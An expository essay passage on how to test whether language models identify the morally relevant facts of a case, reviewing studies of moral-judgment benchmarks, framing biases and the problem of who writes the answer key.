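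The attributes in the US survival score have this problem in a milder form. Diabetes is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, which raises Black Americans' average score, but they also tend to develop kidney failure younger, which lowers it. Finding the overall effect requires comparing the scores of actual candidates, because it can't be worked out from the list of attributes.

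Even measuring bias requires a view about which features are relevant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to measure it by comparing a Black patient's chance of getting a kidney with a white patient's, "other features being equal". In the example, if district is held equal, the bias disappears, since patients of both races have a 40 per cent chance in the South and a 60 per cent chance in the North. If district is not held equal, the chances of Black and white patients differ by 12 percentage points. Holding district equal would make sense if district mattered because a kidney deteriorates on the way to a distant hospital. It would make much less sense if district mattered only because richer patients live longer, since most survey participants thought wealth should not affect who gets a kidney.

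## Testing whether a system picks out the right facts

The hospital in the last example could check its program for racial bias by comparing offers to Black and white patients, because those outcomes can be counted. Checking whether a system has based a verdict on the right facts is harder, because nobody can inspect a trained language model to find its criterion of relevance, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the verdict. But a tester can vary the cases and see how the answers change.

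### Four tests

Suppose a tester tells a system that Ruth promised to visit Daniel on Sunday but went to a football match instead, and the system answers that she acted wrongly. The tester then adds a relevant fact: Daniel telephoned on Saturday to say that Ruth need not come. If the verdict stays the same, the system has overlooked the call or given it no weight. If the verdict changes, the system may still have reacted to the wrong thing, such as the call's friendly tone. A careful tester therefore also tries a version in which Daniel telephones to say that his sister need not come. The wording is nearly the same, but this call doesn't release Ruth from her promise, so the system should condemn her again. Even if it does, it has passed the test only for this combination of facts. An unchanged verdict can also be correct, as in the practical joke example, where Daniel's broken wrist was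 enough to condemn Ruth with or without the promise.

The tester can also change something that should make no difference, such as the referee's name, the order of the sentences or the wording of the question. The system fails if its verdict changes. A program that answers "wrong" to everything would pass, so a pass means little unless the same system also responds to relevant changes.

Language models complicate both tests because they can answer the same question differently on different runs. If a model answers "wrong" nine times out of ten, whoever the referee is, a tester who runs each version once will get different verdicts in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of comparisons, even though the referee has no influence. Testers can address this by running each version many times and comparing how often each one produces "wrong".

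A tester can check selection more directly by hiding the relevant fact among irrelevant ones. For example, Daniel's Saturday message could appear on page 30 of his phone records, between a pizza order and a dentist's reminder. If the system judges the short version of the story correctly and the long version incorrectly, the fault is probably in how it finds facts, not in how it weighs them. A pass may only mean that the message was easy to spot, for instance because it was the only one that mentioned Ruth. If the tester asks for a list of relevant facts, they have to count superfluous facts as well as missing ones, because otherwise a system can pass by listing everything. If 5 facts out of 100 matter, a list of all 100 misses none of them but includes 95 irrelevant ones.

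The tester can also leave out whether Daniel released Ruth and see whether the system asks. The system fails if it gives a confident verdict at once or asks only about the parking. But a system like ClarifyDelphi, which produces a question for any case, could pass without detecting that a fact was missing, so the tester needs to include complete cases, where the right response is to answer without asking. A system might also ask a good question and then ignore the reply, which the tester can detect only by giving different replies and comparing the verdicts.

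### Cases that have already been sorted

Most published tests leave the system little to select. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. They found only one that required models to extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether models could tell that they needed more information. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest.

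People who write test cases keep the details that obviously matter, drop the distracting ones, use loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a forced choice. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) call this practice pre-highlighting in *Discerning What Matters*. An example is "Ruth broke her promise to a sick friend so that she could watch football. Was that wrong?" Readers also assume that whatever a writer mentions is there for a reason.

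Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six models. For each case, the models had to identify the relevant features, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach an overall judgment and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Other members of the public then compared two answers at a time and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

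The first experiment used 12 cases from published collections and had 590 assessors. The second had 586 assessors and used everyday stories from an unpublished database. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite these stories without morally loaded language and with the relevant features placed among irrelevant details, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. This time academic philosophers also answered the questions.

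The results are in log-odds. If a model's score is β, assessors would prefer its answer to a lay person's with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the published cases, so assessors would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. The table also converts the other scores for that task where the difference from lay people was statistically significant.

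| Model | Preferred to the lay answer, published cases | Preferred to the lay answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than lay people at weighting the features. No model differed clearly from lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This fits the idea that these models could reason about relevant facts once they had them but were worse at finding them. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than lay people at naming missing information, but the question prompted it to do so. The experiment did not test whether a model would withhold a verdict and ask for missing information unprompted.

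The design cannot show that irrelevant detail caused the drop, because the new cases also had neutral wording and were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Either change might have been enough to cause it. A cleaner experiment would use the same 12 stories with and without the irrelevant detail. The comparison also depends on the human answers, which Kilov and colleagues selected as the best available for each case. If the lay answers were better in the second experiment, every model would look worse.

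The assessors also agreed only somewhat more than they would have by chance. In the second experiment, an average of 73 per cent of those who compared the same two answers sided with the majority. Only about nine people compared each pair, so random choices would have put about 64 per cent of them in the majority on average. Kilov and colleagues confirmed that the agreement was greater than chance.

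The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any task. This may mean that philosophers have no special skill at picking out relevant facts, or only that lay people, who were the assessors, do not prefer the facts philosophers pick.

The experiment is good evidence that tests with tidy cases can make a system look more capable than it is. But all six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so we can infer little from it about what a model of late 2026 would miss.

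### Wording, order and inaction

There is more evidence about irrelevant changes, because they are easy to produce. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. 404 Media illustrates one finding with a person who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. Anyone who answers "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" should answer "yes" to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", but the models tended to answer "no" to both.

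The first of four studies by Cheung and colleagues had 285 American participants and 22 problems. In the nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than the participants. In the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 participants and reworded dilemmas, confirmed this preference for inaction and found a bias towards answering "no" in most of the models but not in people. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 participants and everyday conflicts from the online forum Reddit.

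The bias towards "no" is a clear failure, because both questions about the roommate offer the same two options and no moral theory could treat the difference in wording as relevant. The preference for inaction is harder to classify. Many philosophers think causing a harm is worse than allowing one, which would make the difference between acting and not acting relevant, but a strict utilitarian would treat it as irrelevant. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not the action would break a moral rule. This counts against the models, because it means respect for rules can't explain the preference.

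In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained only to continue text did not show the two biases, and neither did one that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. The version trained as a chatbot showed both strongly. Maier told Dolan that developers cannot detect such biases by having people rate the answers, a common way of training chatbots. A rater who sees only one version of the question cannot know that the model would contradict itself on the other.

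Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that some earlier claims about language models' moral views were unreliable because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the answers.

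A system can also pass a test of this kind while it still has the fault. Suppose a model has no opinion about a dilemma and, without bias, would answer "yes" half the time. It tends to accept whatever a question proposes, which adds 20 percentage points to "yes", and to choose the answer printed last, which adds 20 points to that answer. If "yes" comes first, the two tendencies cancel, and the model looks perfectly coherent because it answers "yes" half the time both to "Do you approve?" and to "Do you oppose?" If "yes" comes last, it answers "yes" to both questions 90 per cent of the time.

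Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated such influences by independently varying the direction of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. The study put 20 dilemmas to ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials. Biases due to question format were widespread but differed from model to model. Several of the newest models showed almost no effect when Huang only reversed the question, but the fuller design revealed a strong bias toward one verdict that the reversal had hidden. Asking the models to reason first changed these biases without removing them. Letting a model state its decision in free text and having another model record it helped more. These results suggest that the problem had changed form by 2026 but had not disappeared.

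There is less evidence about relevant changes. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from the laboratory where Kilov and Lazar work, describes a 2024 study in which Yuan and colleagues gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas with two defensible options. The models chose truth over loyalty 93 per cent of the time, and their preferences hardly changed when the researchers added bad consequences. They gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60 to 80 per cent of the time. Ignoring the consequences could by itself reflect a firm principle, since some people would tell the truth whatever happened, but the models do not seem to be following a principle about truth, because their answers also changed with the wording.

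### Marking the reasoning

A system may reach a correct verdict on the basis of the wrong facts. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) make this the central problem in their *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model trained on hundreds of stories about broken promises could condemn Ruth by imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem". The difference would show up in an unusual case where the familiar answer is wrong.

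Haas and colleagues recommend tests that try to expose a false appearance of competence, as well as tests that look for positive evidence of competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes one difficulty they raise, which is that moral and non-moral considerations interact, and cases also contain morally irrelevant ones. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, says the question of competence needs an answer before anyone relies on a model to decide how to allocate organ transplants.

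A test of competence can grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) is a set of 1,000 moral scenarios, each with at least 20 criteria for grading reasoning about it. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria. About 39 per cent of them concern identifying relevant considerations. Others concern how the reasoning weighs those considerations, or whether the advice is helpful and harmless. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and those with negative weights describe things the reasoning should avoid.

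The researchers tested 14 models from 2025 on half of the scenarios and marked the reasoning they wrote before answering. On average, the models met 52.7 per cent of the criteria for identifying considerations and 47.9 per cent of those for combining them logically, compared with 81.1 per cent for avoiding harmful advice. For identifying considerations, the scores of some of the best-known models were:

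| Model | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% |

In one scenario about using AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients. A test that checked only its verdict might have missed this serious omission.

The ranking gives limited information about how well the models reason. Companies such as OpenAI usually publish only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may leave out considerations the model used. Longer reasoning also meets more criteria, and in three of the model families the smallest model scored highest, perhaps because small models need to write out more steps. A long text, like the list of all 100 facts, can earn marks for things that had no influence on the answer. When the researchers corrected for length, the quality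 of the reasoning was only moderately correlated with that of the final answer, at 0.47, and with 14 models this could be due to chance. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed had tested whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict.

A combined test would be more convincing. If a model's stated reason for condemning Ruth is Daniel's six-hour wait, the tester can shorten the wait to five minutes. The verdict should then be milder, or the stated reason should change to something else, such as the promise itself.

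### Who writes the answer key

A tester who expects the verdict on Ruth to change when Daniel releases her has already decided that the release is relevant. Snoswell and colleagues define morally relevant features as those that "reasonably ought to have some bearing" on what to do. Testers, unlike Firth, can use such a definition without circularity, but it does not tell them which features qualify. They have to decide that themselves, at least for the cases in the test, whereas Firth avoided the question.

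Of the 69 papers in the survey, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 used the more modest test of whether a verdict was reasonable, and 28 measured consistency.

Expert agreement is the obvious reference standard, but it is easy to overestimate. In *MoReBench*, pairs of experts agreed well on whether a piece of reasoning met a criterion (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They might still have disagreed about which criteria to include. One expert wrote each list of criteria and another reviewed it, so nobody knows how similar their lists would have been if they had written them independently. When other experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning about 30 of the cases, they scored about 0.54 on average out of a maximum of 1. They had only about 500 words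 each, but they may also have disagreed with the list writers about what mattered. Experts who argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same, so the lists did not obviously favour one side.

Combining more experts does not always help. Snoswell and colleagues cite work by Christian List and Philip Pettit on how majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose three experts consider whether Ruth was wrong to burn letters she had promised her dying aunt she would keep. They all accept that burning them was wrong only if the answers to two other questions are both "yes".

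| | Is breaking a binding promise wrong if it hurts nobody? | Does a promise still bind after the other person dies? | Was it wrong to burn the letters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but an answer key based on the majority would require a system to accept both reasons and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

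A system that passes such a test has matched the judgments of certain people at a certain time. This is useful to a hospital that wants a program to notice what its ethics committee would notice, but it does not show that the committee is right. Experts can also write an answer key for a single moral theory. *MoReBench* includes 150 scenarios scored this way, with criteria for five theories. Models scored about 65 per cent on both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning and 58 per cent on virtue ethics. Experts probably agree more easily about what a utilitarian should consider than about what everyone should consider. But the result then holds only if the theory is right, so it is conditional, like the artificial moral advisor's advice.

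Another reply is to test only clear cases. Almost everyone would agree that Daniel's release matters and that the bricks in the hospital don't. Snoswell and colleagues think moral evaluation generally has no ground truth except in extreme cases, and they suggest checking that a system's verdicts stay within the range of reasonable disagreement.

Testing a system on clear cases can show that gross errors are rare, and how rare. If a system passes 300 clear cases chosen at random from a larger collection, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of the collection, because a system that failed on 1 per cent would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Kilov and colleagues used 12 cases in each of their experiments, and a perfect record on 12 cases would rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent.

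Passing the clear cases doesn't guarantee that a system will pick out the right facts in unclear ones, which are often the cases people want help with. A program that allocates kidneys could pass every clear case and still take a patient's children into account in a way that half the public rejects. Someone also has to decide which cases are clear and which facts matter in them, and slaveholders would probably have left out their slaves' grief.

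The remaining reply is to test only for consistency, which seems to need no answer key. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to measure competence by structural conditions of this general kind, without a human baseline and before anyone decides which values a system should have. This works for changes in wording, because a tester needs only logic to see that a system contradicts itself about the roommate.

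Tests that change more than the wording of a case again need an answer key for which facts are morally relevant. Snoswell and colleagues want a reasonable system to be consistent "over morally similar situations", and two situations are morally similar if they differ only in irrelevant ways. To test whether a system treats a promise to a dead aunt like a promise to a living friend, the tester first has to decide whether the death matters.

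Consistent systems can also disagree with each other. MINT Lab's review describes a study in which seven older models judged more than 10,000 conflicts from Reddit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4 agreed with itself at 0.85 and a Claude model at 0.89, but no two models agreed with each other at more than 0.34. When two models disagree about who is to blame, at most one can be right, and their consistency does not show which.

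It is still sensible to test consistency first, because doing so takes little effort and people with very different moral views can accept the result. If a system's verdict depends on whether the question is about leaving the call or staying on it, the system has no settled judgment to compare with the answers anyone considers correct. The test should not require perfect consistency, though, since people also changed their answers when asked to choose between the same two kidney patients on different days.
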